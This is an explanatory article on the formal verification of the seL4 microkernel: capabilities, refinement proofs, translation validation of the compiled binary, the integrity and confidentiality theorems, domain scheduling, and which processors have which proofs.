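# The formal verification of seL4, and whether proofs are becoming cheap enough to protect whole software stacks

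## What seL4 is and what it means to prove software correct

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, about 10,000 lines of code, nearly all of it in the programming language C. What distinguishes it from other kernels is a mathematical proof, which a computer has checked step by step, that the C code does what a precise written description of the kernel allows and nothing else. A research group in Sydney completed the proof in 2009, and no general-purpose kernel had had one before. Computer scientists call this kind of work formal verification: proving mathematically that a program meets a precise written specification for every possible input. The kernel now runs in electric cars from the Chinese maker NIO and in national security systems, according to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, an overview by the founder of the Sydney group.

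### Kernels and the code that everyone has to trust

A processor runs code in one of two main modes. In user mode, a program can calculate and use its own memory, but it cannot directly operate the disk or network card, or see other programs' memory. Kernel mode has none of these limits. The kernel is the part of the operating system that runs in kernel mode. It divides processor time among programs, decides which memory each one can reach, and does for them what they cannot do themselves. A program's request to the kernel is called a system call.

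The kernel runs without restrictions, so anyone who takes control of it is unrestricted too. Suppose a network driver, the code that operates a network card, copies each arriving packet into a 1,500-byte buffer and never checks the packet's length. A longer packet overwrites the memory next to the buffer. An attacker who chooses the extra bytes well can make the processor execute them, and if the driver is part of the kernel, as it usually is on Linux, they execute in kernel mode. The attacker can then alter any file on the disk and read the passwords in the browser, even if the browser itself has no bugs.

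In *The seL4 Microkernel*, an introduction for newcomers, Heiser (2025) estimates that Linux has about 20 million lines of code. An old rule of thumb in software engineering is that every thousand lines contain one to three bugs, so Linux would have between 20,000 and 60,000. Most are harmless, but an attacker needs only one exploitable bug. A system's trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for a security guarantee to hold and that no proof covers. On an ordinary Linux machine, it includes the whole kernel, even drivers for devices the owner has never used.

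A microkernel is a kernel reduced to a few mechanisms, with drivers, file systems and network software running outside it as ordinary programs in user mode. An attacker can still capture a faulty network driver, but gains only what the driver could reach, which is mainly network traffic. Heiser's group reviewed the known critical Linux compromises and judged that a microkernel design would have prevented 29% of them and reduced another 55% below critical, leaving 16% critical. These figures are best read as a rough guide, because the group builds microkernels and the figures concern a redesigned Linux that nobody has built. A small kernel can still have serious bugs, and commercial microkernels such as QNX and INTEGRITY have had critical vulnerabilities. But a kernel of ten thousand lines is small enough that one can try to prove all of it correct.

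### Threads, address spaces, messages and capabilities

seL4 has no files, no network connections and no drivers beyond one for a timer. It manages ten types of object, and a handful of them are enough to understand the rest. A thread is a running sequence of instructions, the thing to which the kernel gives processor time. An address space is the range of memory that a program can use, and threads in different address spaces cannot touch each other's data unless someone has arranged for them to share it. To cooperate, they send messages through an endpoint, a kind of port: one thread sends a request, and another receives it and replies. Most services that Linux provides inside its kernel become, on seL4, a program at the other end of an endpoint. A whole Linux system can also run on top as a virtual machine, so seL4 is a hypervisor as well, meaning software that runs several virtual machines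 on one computer and keeps them apart.

Programs access all of these objects through capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that gives the program holding it a particular right to a particular object. The kernel keeps each program's capabilities in a table that the program cannot edit directly, and the program refers to each one by its position in the table.

Suppose a machine runs a file converter, a game, and a file server that manages the disk. Whoever sets up the system places a capability in slot 5 of the converter's table, granting the right to send messages to an endpoint where the file server accepts requests about one document. When the converter makes a system call on slot 5, the kernel finds the capability, checks that it includes the right to send, and delivers the message. The game's slot 5 is empty, so if the game makes the same system call, the kernel returns an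 error. Trying other slot numbers does not help, because they all refer to the game's own table, which contains nothing that leads to the file server. The game could get access only from a program that already had it and had the authority to pass it on.

On Linux, a program's access normally depends on who runs it. If Alice downloads and runs a converter, it can open every file she can. In Heiser's version of the example, Alice instead gives the converter one capability for the file it should read and another for the file it should write, and it can access nothing else. Capabilities also control memory. seL4 never allocates memory on its own, so a program creating a thread must supply the memory from a region for which it holds a capability. This prevents the program from using up memory that belongs to others.

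### Testing and proof

All of this depends on the kernel checking capabilities correctly every time. The usual way to gain confidence in code is to run it on many inputs, and a function of two lines is enough to show the limit of that. It should return the absolute value of a number:

```
int abs(int x) {
  if (x < 0) return -x;
  return x;
}
```

A simple function that computes the absolute value of a 32-bit integer gives a wrong answer on most machines for one input out of about 4.3 billion. These integers range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest one has no positive counterpart, and the function returns it unchanged. A tester who tries a million random inputs has about one chance in 4,300 of finding the error. Trying every input takes only a few seconds, but a function of two such integers has 2^64 possible inputs, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second.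 A kernel has far more cases to test, because its behaviour depends on the contents of its memory and on every call that came before.

A proof starts from a specification, the formal statement of what a system must do. For the toy function it could be that the result is never negative and equals either x or −x. The standard notation is the Hoare triple, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare. It consists of a precondition, a program and a postcondition, and it claims that if the precondition holds before the program runs, the postcondition holds when it finishes. With no precondition at all, the claim about `abs` would be:

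`{ true }  r = abs(x)  { r ≥ 0 and (r = x or r = −x) }`

To prove it, take the two branches separately. If x is zero or more, the function returns x and there is nothing left to show. If x is negative, it returns −x, which is positive provided that it fits into 32 bits. It fits for every negative number but one, and there the proof gets stuck, because the claim is false. The programmer can now change the code, or strengthen the precondition to `x > −2,147,483,648`. With the stronger precondition the argument goes through for all the remaining inputs at once, and nobody has run the function. The price is that any code which calls `abs` must now come with a proof that it never passes the forbidden value. Triples about small functions combine in this way into a proof about a large program. (A triple of this kind is silent about a program that never finishes. The seL4 team proved separately that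 every system call returns.)

Much of the work of verifying a kernel goes into invariants, properties that hold before and after every operation. seL4's scheduler, which picks the next thread to run, keeps waiting threads in lists where each entry points to its neighbours on both sides. One invariant is that if A points forward to B, then B points back to A. Adding a thread to the list breaks this property for a few instructions and then restores it. The verifiers have to show that adding a thread leaves the list sound, and that no other operation in the kernel damages it. If the property holds at the start and every operation preserves it, it holds for as long as the kernel runs. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009), the original account of the proof, reports over 150 invariants, and about 80% of the properties the team proved concerned preserving them.

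The specification of the whole kernel is much longer than one line, but it too defines what the kernel does and leaves open how. In the 2009 version, the entry for the scheduler amounts to "take the set of threads that are ready to run, pick any one and switch to it, or else switch to the idle thread". The C code searches its lists in order of priority, and any thread it finds that way is one the specification allows. Functional correctness means that code behaves only in ways its specification allows, and Klein and colleagues proved it for seL4 using an intermediate, more detailed specification. A reader cannot conclude from the scheduler entry that urgent threads run first, because the entry allows any ready thread to be picked.

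Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a cynic might say the proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that mistakes are easier to see in the specification, because it is a third of the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts. Student projects and a port to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the team began verifying it in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, and many of those could still crash the kernel or open a security hole. The 160 defects amount to about 18 per thousand lines, far above the rule of thumb, though this was young code with few users.

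The record since then is better evidence. According to *seL4 Proofs*, a page from the non-profit seL4 Foundation, which looks after the kernel, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009. People have found defects in the parts and configurations that the proof leaves out, such as the version for several processor cores. The latest release, 17.0.0, fixes more of them, and the Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of these. The Foundation is not neutral, but the code is public, and anyone who found a defect in the verified part would become well known for it. Comparing the verified and unverified code is also unusually fair because much the same people wrote both, although the unverified features tend to be harder. The developers still run hundreds of tests on every change, partly to check the unverified code and partly to find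 out whether the specification describes the kernel they meant to build.

### Why a computer's check is worth more than the author's word

The 2009 proof, with its supporting libraries, ran to 200,000 lines, too long for any human referee to vouch for. The team wrote it in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that lets people write proofs and checks every step. Checking a proof is routine, even when finding it took months and a good idea, because each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* says of proofs that "computers are very good at checking them".

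Proof assistants are built around this difference. A small core, the proof checker, accepts or rejects each step, and the rest of the program only proposes steps. The checker rejects a false step even if the author was careless or the automatic search is full of bugs. Isabelle's core is a few tens of thousands of lines and has checked many unrelated proofs. Isabelle can also export a finished proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it again. Authors can temporarily write "sorry" in place of a proof. These gaps stay visible, and the seL4 team tracked its progress by counting them.

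Proof checkers do have bugs. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that after AI agents turned out to be good at finding flaws in the checker of Lean, another proof assistant, its developers shipped four more checkers, one of which has its own proof of consistency. A false theorem would then have to get past several programs written by different people.

A proof checker cannot verify that a specification describes what people wanted, or that the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. For a system built on seL4, the proof removes the kernel's verified C code from the trusted computing base. The specification remains in it, along with the checker, the processor and some low-level kernel code that the proof does not cover.

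### From L4 to the seL4 Foundation

Microkernels date from the 1970s and were long considered slow, because every use of a file or device required messages between programs. In 1993 Jochen Liedtke built L4, which passed messages 10 to 20 times faster than other microkernels of the day, according to the seL4 Foundation's *History*. L4 led to a family of kernels, one of which, from Heiser's group, shipped on billions of Qualcomm modem chips.

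In 2004 the operating systems researchers Gernot Heiser and Kevin Elphinstone joined with Gerwin Klein, a verification researcher, to build seL4, an L4 microkernel that they could prove correct and that would be at most 10% slower than the fastest kernels of the time. They worked at NICTA, a research centre funded by the Australian government. They finished the proof on 29 July 2009, after about 20 person-years of work. The code and proofs became open source in July 2014.

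CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, later absorbed NICTA, and in April 2020 it helped set up the seL4 Foundation to give the kernel a home outside any single institution. In May 2021 CSIRO dropped Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, which linux.conf.au's *The seL4 Foundation* calls "a near-death experience". The University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney then funded the group, which continues its research there under Heiser. The leaders of the proof work had founded a company, Proofcraft, in April 2021, and it now maintains and extends the proofs. It completed the set of security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026 (Proofcraft, 2026). The Foundation, which began as a project under the Linux Foundation, is now an independent Swiss association, with Heiser as chair and June Andronick, the head of Proofcraft, as chief executive.

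For most of this time, few other programs had a proof like seL4's, because hardly anyone could afford one. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reported that AI agents at Google DeepMind had written about 6.5 million lines of checked proof for the software library behind the messaging app Signal. This raises the questions of what protection the seL4 proof gives people who run programs on the kernel, and whether they can now get the same protection for the rest of the computer.

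## How the seL4 proof connects the specification to the machine code

The seL4 proof protects a running system only if it covers the machine instructions that the processor executes. The specification describes sets of threads and trees of capabilities, while the compiled kernel moves 32-bit or 64-bit numbers between registers and memory. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) explains how the Sydney group connected the two. The group described the kernel at several levels of detail and proved that each description agrees with the one above it.

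The sizes below are for the 2009 kernel, except for the binary, which Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) compiled from a slightly later version for *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*.

| Layer | What it contains | Size | Proof linking it to the layer above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | What each system call does | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | (top layer) |
| Executable specification | The data structures and algorithms | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, generated from 5,700 lines of Haskell | 110,000 lines |
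| C code | The kernel's source | 8,700 lines of C, or 15,000 lines in Isabelle | 55,000 lines |
| Binary | The compiled kernel | 11,736 instructions | Automatic |

All the proofs about seL4 together now run to well over a million lines, by Heiser's count.

### Refinement, one step at a time

A concrete system refines an abstract one if the abstract one allows everything that the concrete one can do. For a kernel, this covers only what programs can observe, such as their registers, their memory and the results of their system calls, so the kernel's internal bookkeeping can take any form.

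A kernel may run for years, and nobody can compare executions of that length directly. Forward simulation reduces the comparison to a single step. The verifier first defines a relation R between states, where R(s, t) means that the abstract state s and the concrete state t describe the same situation. What remains to prove is this:

```
if    R(s, t)  and the concrete step takes t to t′
then  some abstract step takes s to an s′ with  R(s′, t′)
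```

The same R has to work for every step the system can take. If it does, and the system starts in related states, then the first step leads to related states, so the second does too, and so on for as long as the kernel runs.

A toy scheduler illustrates this. In the abstract version, a state is a set of ready threads and the thread now running, and a step runs any thread in the set. The concrete version has a queue instead of the set, and a step runs the first thread in the queue and moves it to the back. Let R hold when the queue contains exactly the threads in the set and both versions are running the same thread.

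Suppose thread 1 is running, the set is {1, 2, 3} and the queue is [2, 3, 1]. The code picks thread 2 and leaves the queue as [3, 1, 2]. The abstract version can also pick thread 2, because 2 is in the set, and the two states are then related again. The abstract version could have picked thread 3 instead, but only the code's steps need a match. In general, R guarantees that the first thread x in the queue is in the set, so the abstract version can pick x too. Moving x to the back does not change which threads the queue contains, so R still holds.

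This assumes that the queue has a first thread. If the queue were empty, the code would read garbage, so either the programmer adds a check or the verifier proves that the queue is never empty. seL4 has the check, and switches to an idle thread. Suppose that some other system call makes thread 3 wait for a message. The specification removes 3 from the set, but the programmer forgets to take it off the queue. R holds before the call but not after it, so nobody can complete the proof for that call. The verifier therefore finds the bug in the call that caused it, whereas a user would notice it only later, when the scheduler ran a thread that should have been waiting.

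Forward simulation alone would hold for a kernel that froze on every call, because the kernel would never complete a step that needed matching. A separate proof that every system call returns rules this out. Klein and colleagues also proved that the code never fails, where failure means a deliberate halt, an access to an invalid address or a breach of the C standard.

The model also includes the steps of programs that run on the kernel, and allows a program to change any memory it can reach to any value. The proof therefore covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

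The seL4 team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. Most C functions have a counterpart in each specification, so the team could work through the kernel function by function and then combine the results.

### The abstract specification and the Haskell prototype

The abstract specification fully describes each system call as a program sees it, including the binary layout of its arguments and the errors it can return. Internally, it uses sets, lists, trees and mathematical functions, without regard for speed. Its numbers are nearly always 32-bit words, because programs can reach the limits of a word, and the specification has to describe what happens when they do. Any kernel that refines it can run the same compiled programs.

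The executable specification adds how the kernel does all this. For instance, seL4 records which capabilities were derived from which others. The abstract specification represents this record as a tree, and the executable one represents it as a doubly linked list with a few level numbers attached. The executable specification also settles the choices that the abstract one leaves open.

The kernel developers wrote this layer as a working prototype in Haskell, a programming language whose programs are close to mathematical definitions, and a tool translated it into Isabelle. They connected the prototype to a hardware simulator and ran ordinary compiled programs on it, including part of an embedded operating system. Bugs in the translation tool don't undermine the result, because the proof is about the translated text and doesn't depend on the Haskell. The team then wrote the C by hand, because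 Haskell needs supporting software that is much larger than seL4 itself and pauses now and then to reclaim memory, and C translated automatically from the Haskell would have run too slowly.

The first refinement proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, according to Klein and colleagues in 2009. Roughly half of them corrected design errors, such as missing checks on what a program passes in, or a side effect partway through an operation that broke an invariant. The rest made the proof easier. None of the bugs found later in the C code was a flaw in an algorithm. In one of them, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one place in the code checked for zero instead.

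### Why the invariants took so much work

Establishing invariants took 80% of the effort in the first refinement proof. The step-by-step matching of the two specifications took only 20%.

Some invariants are simple, such as that no kernel object sits at address zero and no two objects overlap. Others concern types, such as that a reference meant to point to a thread does point to one. A type-safe programming language would guarantee some of these automatically. The invariants that take the most work to prove are specific to seL4, and the best example is the reuse of memory.

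A program may make a thread from a region of memory that it holds a capability for, then want to reuse the region for a page table, the structure that determines which memory a program can reach. If a kernel queue still pointed to the old thread, the kernel might later write thread data into the page table, and an attacker could use this to reach memory belonging to others. Searching the whole system for leftover pointers would be slow, so seL4 instead checks whether the region's capability has any descendants in the record of which capability came from which. This check takes a single pointer comparison.

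It is far from obvious that one comparison is enough. The proof needs several invariants, which in simplified form are:

- If an object contains references to other objects, a capability for it exists somewhere.
- Every capability for an object inside a region descends from the region's own capability.
- If object x refers to object y, then y holds information that leads back to x.

The second invariant implies that if the region's capability has no descendants, no capabilities exist for the objects inside it. The first invariant then implies that those objects refer to nothing. The third requires any referenced object to hold a reference back, so nothing refers to those objects either. No pointers into the region remain, so the kernel can safely reuse it.

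The team then had to show that every kernel operation preserves all three, including the deletion itself. Any system call that creates, copies or removes a capability could break an invariant about capabilities. Proving that it doesn't often requires further invariants, which every operation must also preserve. The 2009 proof had about 75 invariants on the abstract specification and another 80 on the executable one. Because the team had already proved these, it needed none on the C code, which is one reason the second proof is half as long as the first.

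### Designing a kernel that people can prove

The method described so far treats a system call as one step that starts and ends in a good state. In an ordinary kernel, however, an interrupt can arrive halfway through a call, the kernel can pause one call and start another, and on a machine with several processors two calls can run at the same time. Two processors that execute ten instructions each can interleave them in 184,756 ways. If a call can pause, the code before the pause must leave the kernel in a good state for whatever might run next, and anything that runs during the pause must leave it in a state from which the paused call can continue.

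The designers of seL4 avoided nearly all of this. The verified kernel runs on a single processor core. Many kernels give each thread its own kernel stack, which holds the data of unfinished calls, so that one call can wait while another proceeds. In seL4 all threads share one kernel stack, so a call cannot stop halfway and resume later.

Interrupts stay off almost all the time the kernel is running. Most calls are short enough for this to do no harm, but deleting an object can take too long for a system such as a car's brake controller. The code therefore checks for waiting interrupts at a few chosen points. If it finds one, it leaves the kernel in a consistent state, returns to the entry point, handles the interrupt, and restarts the original call from the beginning, including its checks. The kernel stores the progress of a deletion in the object itself or in the last capability that refers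 to it, so the restarted call does not repeat finished work. In the proof, an interrupted call becomes two or more complete steps.

Most system calls have two phases. The first checks the arguments and the caller's authority without changing anything, and the second carries out the operation and cannot fail. The kernel therefore never has to undo a partly completed operation, and the first phase is easy to verify because it cannot break an invariant.

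These choices reduced speed only slightly. In 2009 a one-way message took 224 processor cycles on seL4 and 206 on OKL4, a related commercial kernel that handled such messages in hand-written assembly code. seL4 used a special C routine, the fast path, for the most common kind of message, and the original proof did not cover it. Klein and colleagues later proved that the fast path behaves exactly like the ordinary route, although it does things in a different order. This took 5,913 lines of proof for 287 lines of C.

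### Giving C code a formal meaning

A proof about C code requires each statement to have an exact mathematical meaning. The C standard is written in English and leaves some behaviour undefined, so a compiler may handle a program that reads through a null pointer, for example, in any way. The team used a tool by Michael Norrish that translates C into definitions in Isabelle. These definitions represent memory as a function from 32-bit addresses to bytes, and further definitions describe how numbers and structures are stored in those bytes.

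For example, the statement `tptr->tcbPriority = prio;`, which sets a thread's priority, becomes an update of the memory function at the address `tptr` plus a fixed offset. Before the update, the tool places a guard, a condition that must hold for the statement to be legal. This guard requires `tptr` to be nonzero and properly aligned. The verifiers must prove that it holds every time execution reaches the statement, usually from the invariant that such references lead to real threads. Guards exist only in the proof, so they don't slow the kernel. Similar guards cover division by zero, arithmetic overflow and the other things the standard forbids.

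The tool accepts a large part of C, but the kernel's programmers could not use `goto`, call functions through pointers, or take the address of a local variable. The last rule was the most inconvenient. It lets the proof treat local variables as separate from the rest of memory, so a write through a pointer can never change one.

A kernel has to break the C standard in a few places. For example, seL4 turns plain numbers into pointers when it handles page tables, which the standard leaves undefined. The Isabelle definitions give this a definite meaning, and most compilers treat it the same way. In 2009, people had to trust that the compiler did so and that it translated everything else correctly.

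### Checking what the compiler produced

The team compiled seL4 with GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Sewell and colleagues cite a study that found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers. One alternative was CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof. But CompCert's definition of C is written in a different proof assistant, Rocq (then called Coq), and is stricter than seL4's about the places where the kernel breaks the C standard, so CompCert's proof does not connect to seL4's. The verified kernel also crashed when the team first compiled it with CompCert, because of an assumption about GCC in the scripts for the linker, the program that combines the pieces of a compiled program into one file.

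Sewell and colleagues used translation validation, which checks a compiler's output for one program rather than proving the compiler correct for all programs. They first translate the machine code into mathematics using an instruction-set model, a formal description of what each machine instruction does. Their model came from Cambridge, and its developers had tested it extensively against real Arm processors. One example in their paper is a function that returns `(i + j) / 2` for two unsigned 32-bit numbers. GCC compiles it to three instructions that add the two registers, shift the result one bit to the right, and return. A decompiler extracts the formula that these instructions compute, along with a proof, checked by the proof assistant HOL4, that the formula matches the instructions' behavior in the model.

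Both versions of the function then go into a common format, and an SMT solver compares them. An SMT solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula or establishes that there are none. Here it searches for some i and j for which `(i + j) / 2` differs from the sum shifted right by one bit, and it shows that none exist without trying the 2^64 pairs one by one. The C function computes some averages incorrectly because the sum of two large numbers wraps around. For example, it gives zero as the average of 2,147,483,648 and itself. The binary passes the comparison because it gives the same wrong answer. The refinement proof above this comparison covers whether the C code is right.

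This step depends on the guards. A compiler may replace the test `x + 1 > x` with "true" if x is a signed number, because the standard forbids the overflow that would make the test false. Without the guards, the solver would report a mismatch for the largest possible x. But the verifiers have already proved that signed overflow never happens in seL4, so the solver can assume this.

Loops are harder to check because a solver can consider only a fixed number of steps. If the compiler has replaced a loop that runs four times with four copies of its body, the solver shows that a fifth pass is impossible. Otherwise the tool looks for a point in the C loop and a point in the compiled loop that execution reaches in step, and proves by induction that the variables agree there every time. Its first guess succeeded for 33 of the 43 loops, and the hardest loop took 84 attempts.

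The comparison succeeded for 234 of the 260 functions at GCC's first optimisation level and took 59 minutes on one processor core. The other 26, which contained special hardware instructions or belonged to the start-up code, were all outside the original proof. Sewell and colleagues found no compiler bugs but did find small disagreements between GCC and the Isabelle definitions. For instance, GCC assumes that pointers to different types never lead to the same address, and the definitions did not include this assumption. The team strengthened the guards, and the old proofs needed almost no changes.

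Developers normally compile seL4 at the second optimisation level, which rearranges the code more aggressively than the first. By 2014 the check worked for 214 of 266 functions at the second level. Compiling at the first level instead made the ordinary system calls in the team's benchmark 15% to 27% slower and the fast path 38% slower.

This check removes the compiler, the linker and Norrish's tool from the trusted computing base and adds the instruction-set model, the two SMT solvers and the checking tool. The check is weaker than the Isabelle proofs because Sewell and colleagues did not prove every conversion inside the tool correct. Even so, a compiler bug would now go undetected only if the checking tool also had a bug that hid it. A follow-up paper, *Formal replay of translation validation for highly optimised C*, describes an attempt to repeat the check within Isabelle.

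The check does not exist for every processor. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, it covers all verified C code on one 32-bit Arm board. Heiser (2021) announced in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* that it also worked for 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor design, but the Foundation's list does not yet include that result. Extending the check to 64 bits was hard because the number of cases a solver must handle grows exponentially with word size. The list has no such proof for 64-bit Arm or for the x86 processors in most PCs and servers, so people who run seL4 on those still have to trust the compiler.

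### What functional correctness rules out

The seL4 proof rules out buffer overflows without a separate theorem about them. If the code wrote past the end of an array, it would break a guard, and if it ran an attacker's bytes as kernel code, it would do something the specification does not allow. The proof excludes both, along with null pointer accesses, infinite loops, arithmetic exceptions and every other kind of undefined behaviour. Whatever arguments a program passes to the kernel, the worst it can get back is a specified error. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proof Implies* also lists memory leaks and the release of memory still in use among the excluded errors.

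All of this applies only to the verified C code, which in 2009 was about 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The rest is start-up code. The proof also assumes that the kernel's few hundred lines of assembly code are correct.

The proof does not cover programs that run on the kernel, so an attacker can still take control of a faulty driver. If whoever sets up the system mistakenly gives a game a capability for the file server, a correct kernel will deliver the game's messages to the server. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2010 that their proof "does not mean that seL4 is secure for any purpose", because security depends on the application and needs its own formal definition.

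The abstract specification does not determine the order in which threads run. It even allows the scheduler to choose the idle thread when other threads are ready, so a kernel that never ran any program would satisfy the scheduling part of the specification. The specification also does not cover how long anything takes.

Some properties proved about a specification may not hold for the code that refines it. Suppose a specification allowed a system call to return any number. Code that returned part of another program's password would refine it, since the password is stored as numbers. A proof that programs cannot learn each other's data under the specification would then not guarantee the same for the code. Refinement does preserve integrity, the property that a program cannot change data without authority. But before Klein and colleagues could prove confidentiality, they had to add detail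 to every layer about which memory each program can reach.

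## What the isolation theorems guarantee, and for which versions of the kernel

Functional correctness establishes what each system call does. But an attacker who has captured a program can make thousands of calls in any order, and some of those calls create or copy capabilities. Nobody can tell by reading the 4,900-line specification whether some long sequence of calls would give the attacker access to another program's memory. The seL4 team therefore proved two general theorems about the specification, one for integrity and one for confidentiality, and the refinement proofs extend both to the C code. When Klein and colleagues described the theorems together in 2014, both held only for 32-bit Arm processors.

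### Integrity: who may change what

Both theorems start from a policy in the form of a graph. The system's designer sorts all threads, memory pages and other objects into labelled groups and draws an arrow wherever one group has authority over another.

Take a car computer with three components. A brake controller measures the speed and writes it to a page of memory. A dashboard display reads that page. A music player, which opens files from the internet, has no business with either of them. The shared page gets a label of its own:

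```
Controller --write--> Page <--read-- Display

Player
```

Each component also has full authority over itself. The graph is much coarser than the system it describes, since the display alone may hold hundreds of capabilities. It works as an upper bound: the capabilities in the running system fit within the policy if none of them gives its holder an authority for which there is no arrow. Simplified, the integrity theorem is:

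```
if    the capabilities in state s fit within the policy
and   the running component c cannot hand authority to other components
and   the system takes one step from s to s′
then  c had the authority for every change between s and s′
and   the capabilities in s′ still fit within the policy
```

Programs copy and delete capabilities all the time, so a policy that fits now might not fit a second later. The last line guarantees that the policy still fits after each step, so the theorem covers every sequence of steps.

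Suppose an attacker takes over the player with a doctored music file. No code the attacker runs there can alter the speed in the shared page, stop the controller's threads or rearrange the display's memory. An attacker who captures the display can show the driver a false speed, because the display controls the screen, but cannot change the number in the page. The controller is allowed to write to the page, so the theorem does not rule out a controller bug that writes 50 when the car is doing 120.

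Authority to send a message also lets a program change another program's state. If the display is waiting at an endpoint to which the player may send, the player's call changes the display's registers, where short messages arrive, and makes the display ready to run. The policy must then include an arrow for sending. The theorem permits these changes but not, for example, a change to the display's page tables.

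The condition about handing over authority limits which designs the theorem can cover. Messages on seL4 can carry capabilities if the sender's endpoint capability includes the right to grant them. If the controller could send capabilities to the display, it could give the display write access to the page, and a fixed graph would no longer describe the system. The designer would then have to put both under one label, and the theorem would not guarantee isolation between them. A program that manages memory for all the others has control over them, so the theorem does not limit what it can do to them. That program has to be correct, but the kernel's proof does not cover it.

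### Confidentiality: comparing two runs

Integrity does not restrict reading. A kernel that let the player read all of the controller's memory would satisfy the theorem above.

It is less obvious how to state that no information leaks to the player. One run of the system is not enough to show this, because a number in the player's memory could be a leaked speed or a coincidence. The seL4 team used a definition called noninterference, which compares two runs. For example, two copies of the car computer might differ only in information the player isn't allowed to read, with one car doing 50 km/h and the other 120. If the player's memory, registers and system call results are the same in both copies at every later moment, then nothing the player can read reveals the speed. Noninterference requires this for every pair of starting states that are identical in everything the player can read.

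Information may flow from the controller to the display, so for the display the two runs must also agree on the controller's data and may differ only in the player's. For the controller, they may differ in everything about the display and the player.

As with refinement, the proof reduces whole runs to a single step. Write `s ~u t` if component u cannot tell state s from state t:

```
if    s ~u t
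and   the same component c runs next in both
and   s ~c t, in case information may flow from c to u
then  s′ ~u t′
```

Let u be the player and c the display. No information may flow between them. The display has no authority to change anything the player can read, so by the integrity theorem, what the player can read is the same in s and s′, and in t and t′. It was already the same in s and t, so it is the same in s′ and t′.

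Now let u be the display and c the controller, which is allowed to write to the page. The verifiers have to show that the outcome depends only on data that are the same in both runs. For instance, the result of the controller's call must not depend on anything in the player's memory. This is harder to prove than integrity, because the proof has to cover everything the kernel reads while it handles a call, including its own records. The specification must also determine each call's result, because otherwise the two runs could return different results.

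In the car, the theorem rules out any flow from the display back to the controller, so information about the driver's chosen route cannot reach the controller. It permits any flow through the page, so if a programmer carelessly stores an encryption key there, the display can read it even though the kernel is working correctly. If the designer later adds a channel from the display to the player, the speed can reach the player too, and the theorem then guarantees only that it must pass through the display to get there.

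The choice of a shared page for the one-way flow matters because the sender of an ordinary seL4 message waits until the receiver is ready, so the controller would learn something about the display each time it sent one. In the formal model, a page that one side writes and the other only reads reveals nothing about the reader to the writer. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains that it can on real hardware, because the reader's accesses change the processor's caches and the writer can detect this from how long its own accesses take. The theorem covers leaks through what the kernel stores but not timing channels.

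### Why confidentiality needs a fixed schedule

The one-step condition requires the same component to run next in both executions, and an ordinary scheduler does not ensure this. If the display has a higher priority than the player, the player runs only while the display is waiting. An attacker who controlled both could send a message from the display to the player by keeping the display busy for a one and idle for a zero.

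seL4 has a domain scheduler to prevent this. The designer assigns every thread to a domain, and the kernel works through a table of domains and durations, such as 2 milliseconds for the controller, 5 for the display and 3 for the player, and then starts again. Threads compete by priority only within their own domain. If the display has nothing to do, the processor idles for 5 milliseconds out of every 10, and the player gets no more time than before. The seL4 Foundation notes that confidentiality holds between domains and not between arbitrary threads, so two components that share a domain have the integrity theorem between them but not the confidentiality theorem. Putting every component in its own domain can therefore waste a lot of processor time, and the kernel numbers domains with a single byte, which limits a system to 256 of them.

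Until this year, developers wrote the table in a C file and compiled it into the kernel. Any change to the schedule produced a new binary, which the proof about the old one did not cover. *Runtime Domain Schedules* (Klein, Kolanski and Zupancic, 2025) proposed letting a program set the table while the system runs, if it holds a special capability for domains. Proofcraft implemented and verified the change, which came out on 31 March 2026 with the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release* (2026).

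The kernel now keeps an array that can hold several schedules one after another, with room for 100 entries by default. A pointer marks the start of the current schedule, and moving it switches the whole system to another schedule at once. An aircraft could have one schedule for the ground and another for flight, or a server could give virtual machines long slices while they start up and shorter ones afterwards.

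If a program used a secret to decide when to switch schedules, every domain could notice the switch. The confidentiality proof therefore applies when the domain capability no longer exists or nobody uses it. A designer can load the schedule at start-up and then delete the capability. If a trusted control program keeps it instead, confidentiality depends on how that program behaves. Klein and his co-authors also considered moving domain scheduling out of the kernel, but rejected this because isolation would no longer be a property of seL4 and they saw no way to repair the theorem.

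### Which processors have which proofs

Each proof covers a particular version of the kernel, and each type of processor needs its own proofs because the code that handles memory and registers differs. According to *The seL4 Report* (Heiser, 2022), the security proofs for 64-bit RISC-V date from 2021. Those for 64-bit Arm (AArch64) were finished this summer. In May 2026 the seL4 Foundation's list of verified configurations still showed the AArch64 security proofs and the RISC-V proof for the MCS version (described below) as in progress, but Proofcraft has since finished both.

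| Proof | Arm 32-bit | AArch64 | RISC-V 64-bit | x86-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness of the C code | 2009 | 2024 | 2020 | Yes |
| Fast path for messages | Yes | Yes | Under way | No |
| Integrity | 2011 | 2025 | 2021 | No |
| Confidentiality | 2013 | August 2026 | 2021 | No |
| Compiled binary | 2013 | No | Announced in 2021, not on the Foundation's list | No |
| System initialisation | 2013 | Started | No | No |
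| Kernel that runs virtual machines | Functional correctness only | Yes, with integrity and confidentiality | No | No |
| MCS version | First refinement step only | Under way | Functional correctness, June 2026 | No |

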